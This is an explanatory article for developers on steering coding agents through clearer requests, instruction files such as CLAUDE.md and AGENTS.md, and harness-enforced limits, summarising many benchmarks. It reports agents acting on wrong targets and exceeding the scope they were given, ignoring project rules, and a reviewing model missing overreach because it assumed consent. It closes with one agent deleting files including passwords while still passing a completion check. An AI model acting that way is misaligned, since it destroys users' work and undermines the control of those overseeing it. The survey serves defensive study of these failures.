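The first two rows are evidence against the objection, since human developers on average produce much less of what the measures penalise. Some of the human projects may contain agent-written code, but their scores rose only slightly after the start of 2024. The comparison is still uneven, because the agents wrote small programs from scratch while many of the human projects are large and mature. The researchers also took some of the wasteful patterns they looked for from agent-written code, which could make agents look worse.

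So far there is little sign that poor scores lead to trouble later, as they should if the measures capture more than taste. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak correlation with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). But the problems have at most eight checkpoints, and agents did all the later work. A person maintaining a 240-line `main` function for years might have more trouble with it than the agents did.

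The last row of the table suggests that much of the difference comes from default behaviour. When GPT-5.5 was given the list of habits to avoid, its erosion was below the human average and its verbosity was close to it. This matches the study of required architectures, in which agents mostly followed a structure that the request spelled out. However, with the list, GPT-5.5 passed all tests at 9.2% of checkpoints instead of 14.8%, although the comparison may exaggerate the loss because the figures for the plain prompt come from each model's best run. Even with the list, every model's code except GPT-5.4's still got worse from the first checkpoint to the last, though it started out better.

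## Writing the request so that the agent does not have to guess

The list of habits to avoid improved GPT-5.5's code because it supplied preferences that the specification left out. A developer can do the same in any request, before the agent has touched a file. She has three options, and each costs her something different:

- She can write a full specification. This takes the longest, and she has to know what she wants before she sees any code.
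- She can have the agent propose a plan and approve it before any edit. She then has to wait for the plan and read it closely enough to notice a wrong file name.
- She can tell the agent to ask when something is unclear. This takes one sentence, but she has to be there to answer, and the agent has to notice that something is missing.

Clearer requests will not prevent most failures, since Tang and colleagues traced only about 15% of complaints to a vague or incomplete instruction. They mainly reduce how much the agent has to guess, and some guesses do much more harm than others.

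### Missing targets lead to the worst guesses

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench to find out which omissions matter most. It has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Typical tasks are deleting an old branch or rolling back a release. For each one the researchers wrote a complete instruction by hand and then varied it in three ways:

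- **Intent** has four levels, from a full statement of the action to a vague one without context.
- **Target** has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius** has two levels. The instruction places the action either somewhere contained or on a shared or live system, where a mistake affects other people.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 requests in total. The project, the tools and the correct outcome stayed the same, so only the wording could change the result.

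After each run, a program compared the state of the project and its services with their state before. It recorded whether the agent had carried out the intended action (*I*), acted on a wrong target (*W*) or exceeded the necessary scope (*O*):

safe success = *I* and not *W* and not *O*

boundary violation = *W* or *O*

Suppose a developer wants to delete the branch `old-checkout`. An agent that deletes `old-login` instead has acted on the wrong target. An agent that deletes `old-checkout` with Git's force option, which skips the check for unmerged work, has the right target but has done too much to it. These two errors often occur together, for example when an agent deletes every branch whose name starts with `old`.

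| Harness and model | Acted | Violation, all runs | Violation, when it acted | Asked | Deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% | 25.7% | 2.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% | 18.6% | 0.2% |
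| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

"Deferred" means the agent only analysed the problem, wrote a plan or reported a dry run. The remaining runs ended without a usable reply.

Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but the range over all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 had the most violations overall and also the most safe successes (36.8%), because it nearly always acted. It would rank first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

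How clearly the request identified the target mattered most. When the target had a unique name, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes, compared with 8.6% when it had the vaguest description. The share with a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. The 8.6% is not very surprising, since an agent that has to pick one of several matching objects will usually pick wrong, but the agents should not have picked one at all.

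Agents also exceeded the necessary scope less often when the request named the target. Of the runs in which an agent acted, 87.0% went beyond that scope with the vaguest description. With a unique name, 31.4% still did, so a request has to limit the action as well as identify the target.

Developers also cannot count on an agent to be more careful when the stakes are higher. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained setting and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one.

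How often agents asked depended on the model and the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it. They also found that agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. This is probably because "which branch?" is an obvious question, while an agent given a vague intent has nothing specific to ask about.

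These rates come from agents running without a confirmation step, and two of the three models are small versions, so a stronger model that has to ask permission may do better. The tasks are also about operations, not about where to put code. But the shop's request to "limit failed logins" has the same gap, because two handlers accept logins and it names neither.

### Telling the agent to ask

Telling an agent to ask when something is unclear works only if the model can recognise that it is unclear. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, tested this with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. GPT-4o summarised each issue, keeping the technical terms but dropping most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Vague issues written by real users tend to include more code snippets and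 error messages, so the summaries are harder to solve but should be easier to recognise as vague.

Each agent received either the original or the summary, along with one of three instructions. The mildest allowed questions if anything was unclear, the middle one told the agent to check that it had all the necessary information before proceeding, and the strongest described questions as critical to success. The table shows how often the agent made the right choice, which was to ask questions if it had the summary and not if it had the original.

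| Model | Mild | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, so it scored 50%, as any agent that never asks would. With the middle instruction, Llama 3.1 asked too often, raising questions on 95% of the clear issues. The same instruction can therefore make one model useful, make another annoy its user, and have no effect on a third. Without any instruction about questions, the models almost never asked.

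In a separate experiment, the researchers required the agents to ask the user questions. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and had the full issue and a list of the files to change. Every model solved significantly more of the vague issues than it did without asking questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

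These figures are shares of the full score. The share of the lost score that asking questions recovered can be much smaller, as a later experiment shows. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) compared a single agent that both wrote the code and watched for missing information with a pair of agents that split those jobs. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, adds the scores for an agent that couldn't ask questions and for one that had the complete issue. All four setups used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

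| What the agent had | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Vague issue, no questions | 54.8% |
| Vague issue, one agent that codes and asks | 61.2% |
| Vague issue, a second agent that watches for gaps | 69.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.4% |

With a vague request, the agent that couldn't ask questions still reached 78% of the score achieved with a full request, a drop of 15.6 percentage points. The single agent recovered 6.4 of those points, and the pair recovered 14.6.

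According to the blog post, the pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three per task. The tasks where it asked nothing were evidently easier, since the agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6% of them and the pair 76.9%. Another model, Kimi K2.6, asked nearly nine questions per task in the same set-up and also solved 69.4% of the issues. The single Claude agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the run, when it may already have written code based on a guess.

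A developer could imitate the second agent by having a fresh session read the request and the project and list what is missing before the coding starts, though this extrapolates from the experiment. However, *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents often fail to ask necessary questions with both the two-agent approach and a plain instruction to ask. The paper proposes a rival method and tests it with newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

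Good questions are about things the developer knows but the code doesn't show. The Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* explored the project first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about behaviour. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and learned little more, because some of the answers were already in the code. Deepseek-v2 asked for implementation details that the user often couldn't supply.

*ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a request to "organize" a list. One model asked whether that meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Another first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the sorting order. A third sorted the list by ascending ID without asking.

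### Questions compared with a full specification

Answers help less when the agent has to build a whole project from them. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on vague requests to rebuild 480 existing open-source projects. To make the requests, the researchers wrote detailed specifications of the projects and shortened them from an average of 6,764 tokens (words or parts of words) to 276. The agent could ask up to 16 questions, and a simulated user answered from prepared records so that it couldn't invent requirements.

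The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the checks. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements (73.7% against 69.6%) but passed slightly fewer checks.

On the 50 smallest projects, Peng and colleagues also gave the agents the vague request with every available answer attached. Four of the six models still did better with the original specification, which had the same information in a coherent order. Letting GLM-5.1 ask more questions didn't close the gap either. It passed 22.9% of the checks when it could ask 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24.

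Runnable examples helped far more. GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8% when files with sample inputs and expected outputs were added to its working folder, even though it could already get the same examples by asking. The agent could now run its code against the examples and correct it, instead of assembling a test from scattered answers. A developer with ten minutes to work on a request would probably gain more from writing one test file than another page of description.

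Even a careful specification can have gaps. *TestJack* (2026) audited DeepSWE, whose task descriptions were written from scratch and reviewed, and found 29 of the 113 underspecified. Two of these descriptions had two sensible readings. In each case, the reference solution followed one reading, while every audited solution followed the other and still passed the official tests.

### Approving a plan before any edit

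In plan mode, a coding agent reads the project and proposes what it will do before it changes anything. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, Codex CLI's plan mode gathers context, identifies ambiguities and presents a structured plan. Claude Code has a similar step, and many of the users in SWE-chat stopped the agent at that point.

A plan lets the developer see guesses that the agent did not identify as guesses. If the plan for the login limit includes a new file called `src/lib/loginLimiter.ts`, she can see that the agent has missed the existing rate limiter and correct it in one sentence. If the plan is only "add rate limiting to the login flow", she can't rule out any of the three unwanted versions. So she should ask for the files the agent will create or change, the existing code it will reuse and the assumptions it has made.

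*UnderSpecBench*, *Ambig-SWE* and *ICAE-Bench* have no condition in which a person approves a plan, so they don't measure how much approval helps. The agent can also depart from an approved plan, so the developer still has to compare the plan with the diff.

### The login request, rewritten

*AM-Bench* (2026) divides the content of a request into goal, context and constraints, each of which can be ambiguous or missing. "Limit failed logins" has a rough goal and nothing else. With the gaps filled, the request might look like this (the file names are invented, like the shop):

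> Limit failed logins. After five wrong passwords for one account within 15 minutes, refuse further attempts on that account until the 15 minutes are over. A successful login resets the count. Put the rule in a new file, `src/services/lockout.ts`, and call it from `src/api/login.ts` and `src/api/mobileLogin.ts`. Count attempts with the existing limiter in `src/lib/rateLimiter.ts`. Don't change the limiter, the password rules or anything else in the two handlers. The only other new file should be `src/services/lockout.test.ts`, which should test both handlers. Before you edit, check that the limiter can count by account and reset. If it can't, or if you find a third place that checks passwords, stop and ask me. You are finished when the new test and all existing tests pass. List the changed files in the chat. Don't commit or deploy.

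| Clause | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Five attempts, 15 minutes, by account, with a reset | Misread intent, and a counter that never resets |
| The new file in `src/services` | A business rule inside a request handler |
| Both handlers by name | A limit that the mobile app bypasses |
| The existing limiter | A second limiter to maintain |
| What not to change | Overreach, such as a longer minimum password |
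| No other files, and a list in the chat | Summary documents, demo scripts and leftover logs |
| Check the limiter, then ask if it doesn't fit | A silent workaround based on a guess |
| Finished when the tests pass, no commit or deployment | Stopping before the code works, or carrying on after it does |

Developers often leave out the file name. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) found that 35.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and 41.2% in the harder SWE-bench Pro, mention neither the faulty file nor the faulty function. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of issues when it asked where to make the change and 37.9% when it didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was smaller, at 67.2% to 60.8%. The models chose when to ask, so the issues may have differed in other ways, but newer models seem to need less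 help finding existing code. They still can't look up where the developer wants a new file.

The third paragraph specifies what the developer has not consented to, but it is only text in the prompt, and the harness won't stop an agent that ignores it.

Writing all this takes several minutes, which is too long for renaming a variable but reasonable for a rule that can lock customers out. It also makes the developer think through the change. She had planned to add a single line to the login handler, and she notices that the mobile app needs one too only when she lists the handlers.

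She can still specify the wrong thing. The limit counts failed attempts by account, so anyone who knows a customer's email address can lock that customer out by typing five wrong passwords. A good agent might have asked about this choice when the vague request left it open, but it has little reason to question a choice she has already made unless she also asks for a plan with any objections.

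## Writing project rules the agent will follow

Much of the rewritten login request would also apply to the shop's next feature. Business rules would still belong in `src/services`, the mobile app would still have its own handler, and the developer still wouldn't want summary documents. She can write these things once in an instruction file, which the harness sends to the model in every session, though the model may not follow them.

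### How a rule reaches the model

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa et al., 2026) explains that most harnesses look for an instruction file when a session starts, add its text to the prompt and keep it there while the agent works. A project that needs both `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` can keep the rules in one and point the other to it.

A long file takes up space in every session, so Claude Code also has places for rules that matter only some of the time. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) compares these places.

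| Where the rule is | When the model receives it | After the harness summarises a long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` in the root folder | At the start of every session | Claude Code reads the file again |
| `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder | When the agent reads a file in that subfolder | Gone until the agent returns to the subfolder |
| A rule in `.claude/rules/` limited to certain paths | When the agent touches a matching file | Gone until the agent touches a matching file again |
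| A skill | Name and description at the start, the rest when the agent uses the skill | Restored up to a size limit, with the oldest skills dropped first |

(The guide contradicts itself about path-limited rules. Its summary table has the harness restoring all rules, while its text has the path-limited ones disappearing until they match again.)

A restriction that has to last through a long session is therefore safer in the root file than in the chat, where a summary may omit it. Subfolder files are good for local conventions, but an agent about to misplace code may not have loaded the file that would stop it. If the shop's developer writes "business rules belong here" in `src/services/CLAUDE.md`, an agent that opens only the login handler in `src/api` never receives that rule. The developer has to put it in the root file or write it as a rule limited to `src/api`.

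Claude Code also has output styles, which change the system prompt. Anthropic says the model gives these more weight than instruction files, rules or skills. But by default, a custom style removes the standard instructions on how to limit changes and when to run tests, so a developer who only wanted shorter answers could get an agent that overreaches more.

These methods only add text to the prompt. The model usually follows this text, but Anthropic warns that it can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or after a prompt injection. For anything that must never happen, the guide recommends controls that the harness enforces.

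### How often agents obey the file

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured obedience in real projects. They collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, and matched each commit to the version in force at the time. They then worked in three steps:

1. A language model extracted the instructions and kept 6,552 that were explicit, concrete and possible to check in the resulting files. A rule about naming methods qualified. "Run the linter" did not, because the files don't show whether the agent ran it.
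2. Another model wrote ten checking scripts for each instruction, along with ten pairs of invented commits, one that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This left 4,123 instructions.
3. They ran each script on the commits that touched a relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had such a commit.

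On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and 37.3% never. Some of this split arises because half the instructions had three commits or fewer, and an instruction with a single commit can only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five commits, agents still followed 86.2% either every time or never.

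The scripts are too unreliable to show that over a third of the rules in a typical file are useless. When a researcher checked 94 scripts by hand, only 67 correctly tested their instruction. The most common error was to treat an example in the instruction, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A script with this error would repeatedly fail commits that followed the rule, putting the rule in the "never" group. Many scripts also passed a commit when they found nothing to check, which may have raised the average.

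Rules about architecture, the group closest to code placement, averaged only 38.2% compliance, but there were just 40 of them and the difference from other groups was not statistically significant. Copilot followed its rules more often than Claude Code (66.0% against 52.2%), but the two had different projects and rules, so this doesn't show that Copilot is better at following rules.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a similar figure from the *ContextCov* study, where compliance was 67.0% with the rules only in the prompt and 88.3% with checks outside the model. Mohammadi and colleagues found perfect compliance on short tasks with a few clear rules, which is probably the best case.

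### Effects on success, cost and time

Obeying the file does not necessarily help an agent solve its task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of harness and model with and without instruction files. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no such files, and 138 from its own benchmark, CTXBENCH (called AGENTbench in an earlier version). CTXBENCH covers 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. The tests also included machine-written files, which the agents' own set-up commands generated.

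| Instruction file | Benchmark | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
| Machine-written | CTXBENCH | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written | CTXBENCH | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. Other papers cite this study as showing that instruction files reduce success, which the current version does not support. But the developers' files did significantly better than the machine-written ones, so a developer who lets the agent write its own instruction file should at least edit the result.

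The extra cost came partly from agents following the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, read more files and used the tools named in the instructions. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Such behavior affects the benchmark score only if it changes whether the final tests pass. A team that wants agents to use its own tools might find the extra cost worthwhile.

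The project overview was the least helpful part of the instruction files. Agents with an overview were no quicker to reach the files they needed to change. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, spent extra steps searching for the instruction file and rereading it, although its text was already in the prompt.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, reached a more favourable result by measuring time and tokens. They had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without the project's `AGENTS.md`. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the median output fell from 2,925 tokens to 2,440. The median total token count, including everything the model read, rose by about 1%. They did not test whether the code was correct, and only inspected 50 results to check that the agent had made a real attempt.

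These measures can move in different directions, since an agent that writes less may finish sooner without solving more tasks, and one that runs more tests may cost more without changing the outcome. That can explain only part of the disagreement. Gloaguen and colleagues found that developer-written files made GPT-5.2 use 20% more reasoning tokens, which normally count as output, while Lulla and colleagues found less output from a version of the same model. The choice of tasks may explain this difference, because Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines, from projects whose files described the conventions, the structure and the project itself.

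### Common mistakes in instruction files

Dos Santos and colleagues collected advice from 14 articles and checked the instruction files of 100 popular projects for six mistakes. The counts below exclude cases that a researcher rejected on inspection.

| Mistake | What it looks like | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Style rules that an automatic checker already enforces | 58 |
| Context bloat | 200 lines or more | 42 |
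| Skill leakage | Detailed steps for a rare task, in a file that loads every time | 29 |
| Init fossilization | No change since someone first added the file | 24 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two rules that an agent cannot both obey | 16 |
| Blind reference | A link to another document with no hint of what it contains | 14 |

The catalogue does not test whether any of these mistakes makes agents behave worse, but some clearly could. The file for a project called inkline had one rule to put components in `packages/ui/components` and a later rule to create new ones in `packages/components`, so an agent adding a component breaks one of the rules whichever folder it picks.

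Blind references are risky because agents often don't open a document without a reason to. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a study of projects with a policy on AI contributions, in which agents without a reminder opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs. It also cites an experiment on outdated instruction files, in which adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the current code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

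The evidence against long files is weaker. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines and says that irrelevant text makes agents less likely to follow the rules that matter. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions with one simple rule, to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Agents never wrote this comment unless the file contained the rule, so each comment showed that the agent had followed it.

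Lengthening the file from 25 lines to 500 made no detectable difference. Neither did moving the rule within the file, splitting the instructions across several files, or adding a second file that forbade such comments. The results for length and contradiction are fairly good evidence of no effect, but for position and splitting, McMillan only failed to find one. An agent may also follow a single easy rule in conditions where it would not follow thirty competing ones. Still, cost and upkeep are currently better reasons to keep a file short than improving the agent's obedience.

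The amount the agent had already written did matter. Each additional function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that complied 90% of the time on its first function would comply about 79% of the time on its sixteenth, though the actual decline was uneven and much of it came within the first three or four functions. This suggests that keeping a rule in the prompt is not enough to keep the agent following it, but McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test.

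### Fewer rules for newer models

Anthropic cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, removing the ban on planning documents and other rules. It says it had constrained the models too much. In its own staff's sessions, one request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the skills and the user's message gave conflicting instructions. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it first had to reason about the conflict.

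Many of the old rules were meant to prevent the worst mistakes of earlier models, such as deleting files. Anthropic now leaves many of these decisions to the model's judgement. It also found that tool-use examples made the newer models explore fewer options. It moved detailed instructions for code review and verification into skills.

The only evidence for this is the report of no measurable loss on Anthropic's coding evaluations, and the post doesn't name the evaluations or give scores. If they mainly test whether the code works, they could miss a change in how well agents follow a developer's preferences. In experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, for example, instruction files changed what agents did but hardly changed their success rate.

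The argument also applies better to a vendor's general rules than to a project's own. A model can infer from the existing code how many comments a team writes, but not that the team plans to drop a library next month. Anthropic accordingly advises developers to keep `CLAUDE.md` short, leave out what the agent can learn from the files, and devote most of it to "gotchas", things that would surprise a newcomer to the project. Its example is a project that keeps all its types in one large file. Anthropic's guide from five weeks earlier differs a little, as it includes the directory layout among the things that belong in the file. The results on overviews favour the newer advice for finding existing code, but an agent can't learn from a list of folders which one the team wants for new code.

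### Making the agent prove that it followed a rule

The opposite approach is to keep the rules and check them while the agent works. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZORO*, built a tool that does this in three stages:

- **Before coding**, a language model attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan. The developer can edit the plan and mark a rule as a reminder, as strict, or as one that needs a test.
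- **During coding**, the agent has to submit evidence for each strict rule before it can mark a step as finished. If evidence is missing, Zoro's command returns an error that names the rule.
- **After coding**, the developer comments on how the agent applied the rules, and a language model proposes clearer wording for her to approve.

The researchers tested the first two stages on nine tasks, using Cline, an open-source agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each task once in each of four set-ups. Two software engineers judged the results, and a rule counted as broken if the agent violated it even once.

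| Set-up | Rules followed | Features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in `AGENTS.md` only | 51% | 64% |
| Agent also marks each step as finished | 55% | 65% |
| Rules also attached to the plan | 68% | 61% |
| Agent also has to submit evidence | 80% | 77% |

Agents followed the rules significantly better with full Zoro than with any other set-up, but the differences in completed features were not statistically significant. Attaching the rules to the plan accounted for 13 of the 29 percentage points gained in rule-following. A developer can try something similar without Zoro by asking the agent to cite the relevant rules in its plan.

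Compliance improved most for rules about the agent's conduct, such as asking before it installs a package, rising from 35% to 87%. Compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents can already learn many coding rules from the existing code, but can't learn from it that they should ask first.

Zoro used about four times as many tokens as ordinary coding, which is a lot for a small change. The agent also writes its own evidence, so a convincing explanation does not prove that it followed the rule. The procedure depends on the agent calling Zoro's commands, which it learns about from an instruction file.

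Some of the remaining failures came from how the rules were worded. In a separate study with 12 experienced users, one rule prohibited exposing personal information, so the agent left out the customer ID. The user fixed this by listing what did and didn't count as personal. Users reworded 13 rules after their first task, and the agent applied 12 of them correctly in the second. When an agent breaks a rule, it is worth first checking whether its wording matches what the developer meant.

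### An instruction file for the shop

The shop's root `CLAUDE.md` could be as short as this:

```md
1. Run `npm test` before you finish.
2. Put business rules in `src/services`. Handlers in `src/api` only read
   the request, call a service and send the answer.
3. The website and the mobile app have separate handlers. Account rules
   must cover both.
4. Before writing a helper, check `src/lib`. It already has a rate limiter
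   (`rateLimiter.ts`) and price formatting (`money.ts`).
5. Don't create summary documents or leave scripts behind. Summarise your
   work in the chat.
6. Ask before adding a package or changing the database structure.
7. If this file disagrees with the code, tell me before you edit.
```

Each line is there for a different reason:

1. The agent needs a command it can run to check its work, and agents tend to use the tools that a file names.
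2. This rule prevents the misplaced login limit. It describes what a handler may do as well as where business rules go, so the agent has less room to decide that a small rule can stay in the handler.
3. This is the kind of surprise that Anthropic recommends including.
4. The line names two files and what they contain, so it isn't a blind reference. It should prevent a second rate limiter and a second price formatter.
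5. The shop keeps no documentation in Markdown, so it needs no exception. A newer model may not need the line at all, and the developer could remove it and see whether the clutter returns.
6. This rule is about conduct, the kind that agents in the Zoro study followed least without enforcement. The developer should still look for new packages in the diff.
7. Agents tend to follow an outdated file even when the code contradicts it. This line asks them to report the conflict, but it doesn't replace keeping the file up to date.

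The file doesn't describe the folder layout or include indentation rules, which a formatter can handle. Instructions for releasing a new version would go in a skill. The limit of five attempts in 15 minutes stays in the request because it concerns one feature and, if it were in the file, would take up space in every later session.

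## Setting limits that the harness enforces

One rule in the shop's `CLAUDE.md` is that the agent must ask before it adds a package. If the model doesn't follow the rule and requests the install command, the harness will run the command unless its settings prevent it. The developer can change those settings so that the harness requires her approval first, whether or not the model followed the rule.

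Harnesses and operating systems offer five kinds of limit that don't depend on the coding model's obedience.

| Limit | What it can stop | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | An action that the developer recognises as wrong | An action she approves without reading, or a poor design made up of harmless-looking edits |
| Path rule | Edits to a protected file, or reading a file of passwords | Any change to a file the agent is allowed to edit |
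| Script that checks each action | Whatever a program can recognise, such as a new `SUMMARY.md` or a path outside the project | Faults that only someone who knows the project would notice |
| Sandbox | Damage by shell commands to files outside the permitted folders | Damage inside those folders |
| Separate copy of the project | Changes reaching the main files before anyone has reviewed them | Bad code that the developer later merges, and effects on live services |

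None of these limits can check whether a design is good. For example, to limit failed logins, the agent has to edit `src/api/login.ts`, because the handler there must call the new business rule. The developer therefore can't forbid changes to that file, and a path rule that allows the one-line call she wants also allows the agent to put the whole business rule in the wrong place.

### Rules for paths, commands and individual actions

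Claude Code reads its permission rules from a settings file. For the login task, the shop's developer could write:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(npm install *)", "Bash(git commit *)", "Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Edit(./src/lib/rateLimiter.ts)", "Read(./.env)"]
  }
}
```

The harness lets the agent run the tests without her approval, but requires it before the agent installs a package, commits or pushes. It blocks the agent from editing the existing rate limiter or reading `.env`, where many projects keep their passwords. Her request already told the agent to leave the limiter alone and not to commit, and the harness now enforces both instructions.

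These limits can also have side effects. If the existing limiter can't count attempts by account, an agent that isn't allowed to change it may write a second one. The developer's request still needs the sentence telling the agent to stop and ask in that case.

Rules about commands are weaker than they look, because the harness matches a command's text against a pattern and does not work out what the command will do. Anthropic warns in its documentation that such patterns are not a complete barrier. They catch ordinary mistakes well, but a file that an agent must never touch should be inaccessible to it, which requires a sandbox or a separate machine.

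A script can make finer distinctions than a list of patterns. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI each let a developer register a hook, a script that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block it. A hook for the shop could reject a new Markdown file, a new folder at the top of the project or a path that leads into another worktree. This would prevent most of the clutter and misplaced paths described in earlier sections, but not a second price formatter in `src/services`, because new files are allowed there.

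A separate copy of the code limits an agent only if something stops the agent from editing files outside it. A Git worktree doesn't block those edits, which is how agents could change the main copy in the Cursor users' reports. Running the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds only the separate copy avoids this problem.

### What prompts cost and what they catch

An approval prompt can in principle stop any kind of failure, but only if the person deciding reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that anyone was careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

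To test how carefully people read prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, and developers might be more careful with their own projects. The drop over the session matters more here because it suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the next necessary one less likely to work. A user can also remove a prompt with one hurried click. According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command applies permanently to that command in that project, while for file edits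 the choice lasts until the session ends.

Anthropic was justifying a change to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. It became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

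In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second model reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. It doesn't review file reads or searches. Anthropic also exempts edits inside the project folder because the developer can review them in version control. Auto mode therefore doesn't stop an agent from adding a stray summary file, a misplaced rule or a second rate limiter to the project.

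In the tests described there, the reviewing model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history on the server. Although auto mode doesn't depend on the coding model following instructions, it still depends on a second model to interpret the same vague request.

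Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Even so, the evidence is against asking the user to approve every action. A developer will probably get more protection from reading the plan and from a few prompts for actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic still recommends that a person review actions that change live systems.

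### What agents do when nothing stops them

Qu and colleagues measured how often agents overreach when permission prompts are turned off. They made about 7,500 runs of the 500 harmless tasks in their benchmark, OverEager-Bench, using four harnesses and six models. Each task contains traps, which are actions outside the scope of the request. A run counts as overeager if the agent takes at least one of these actions.

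A trap that catches even careful agents would be useless, so the researchers tried three scripted behaviours on each task, from cautious to reckless. They kept a task only if the reckless script triggered traps that the cautious one avoided. During the real runs, they recorded shell commands and the harness's own tool calls, and compared the files before and after each run.

In the clean-up task with five files, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all of them, including the passwords. It still passed the check for task completion because the rubbish was gone.

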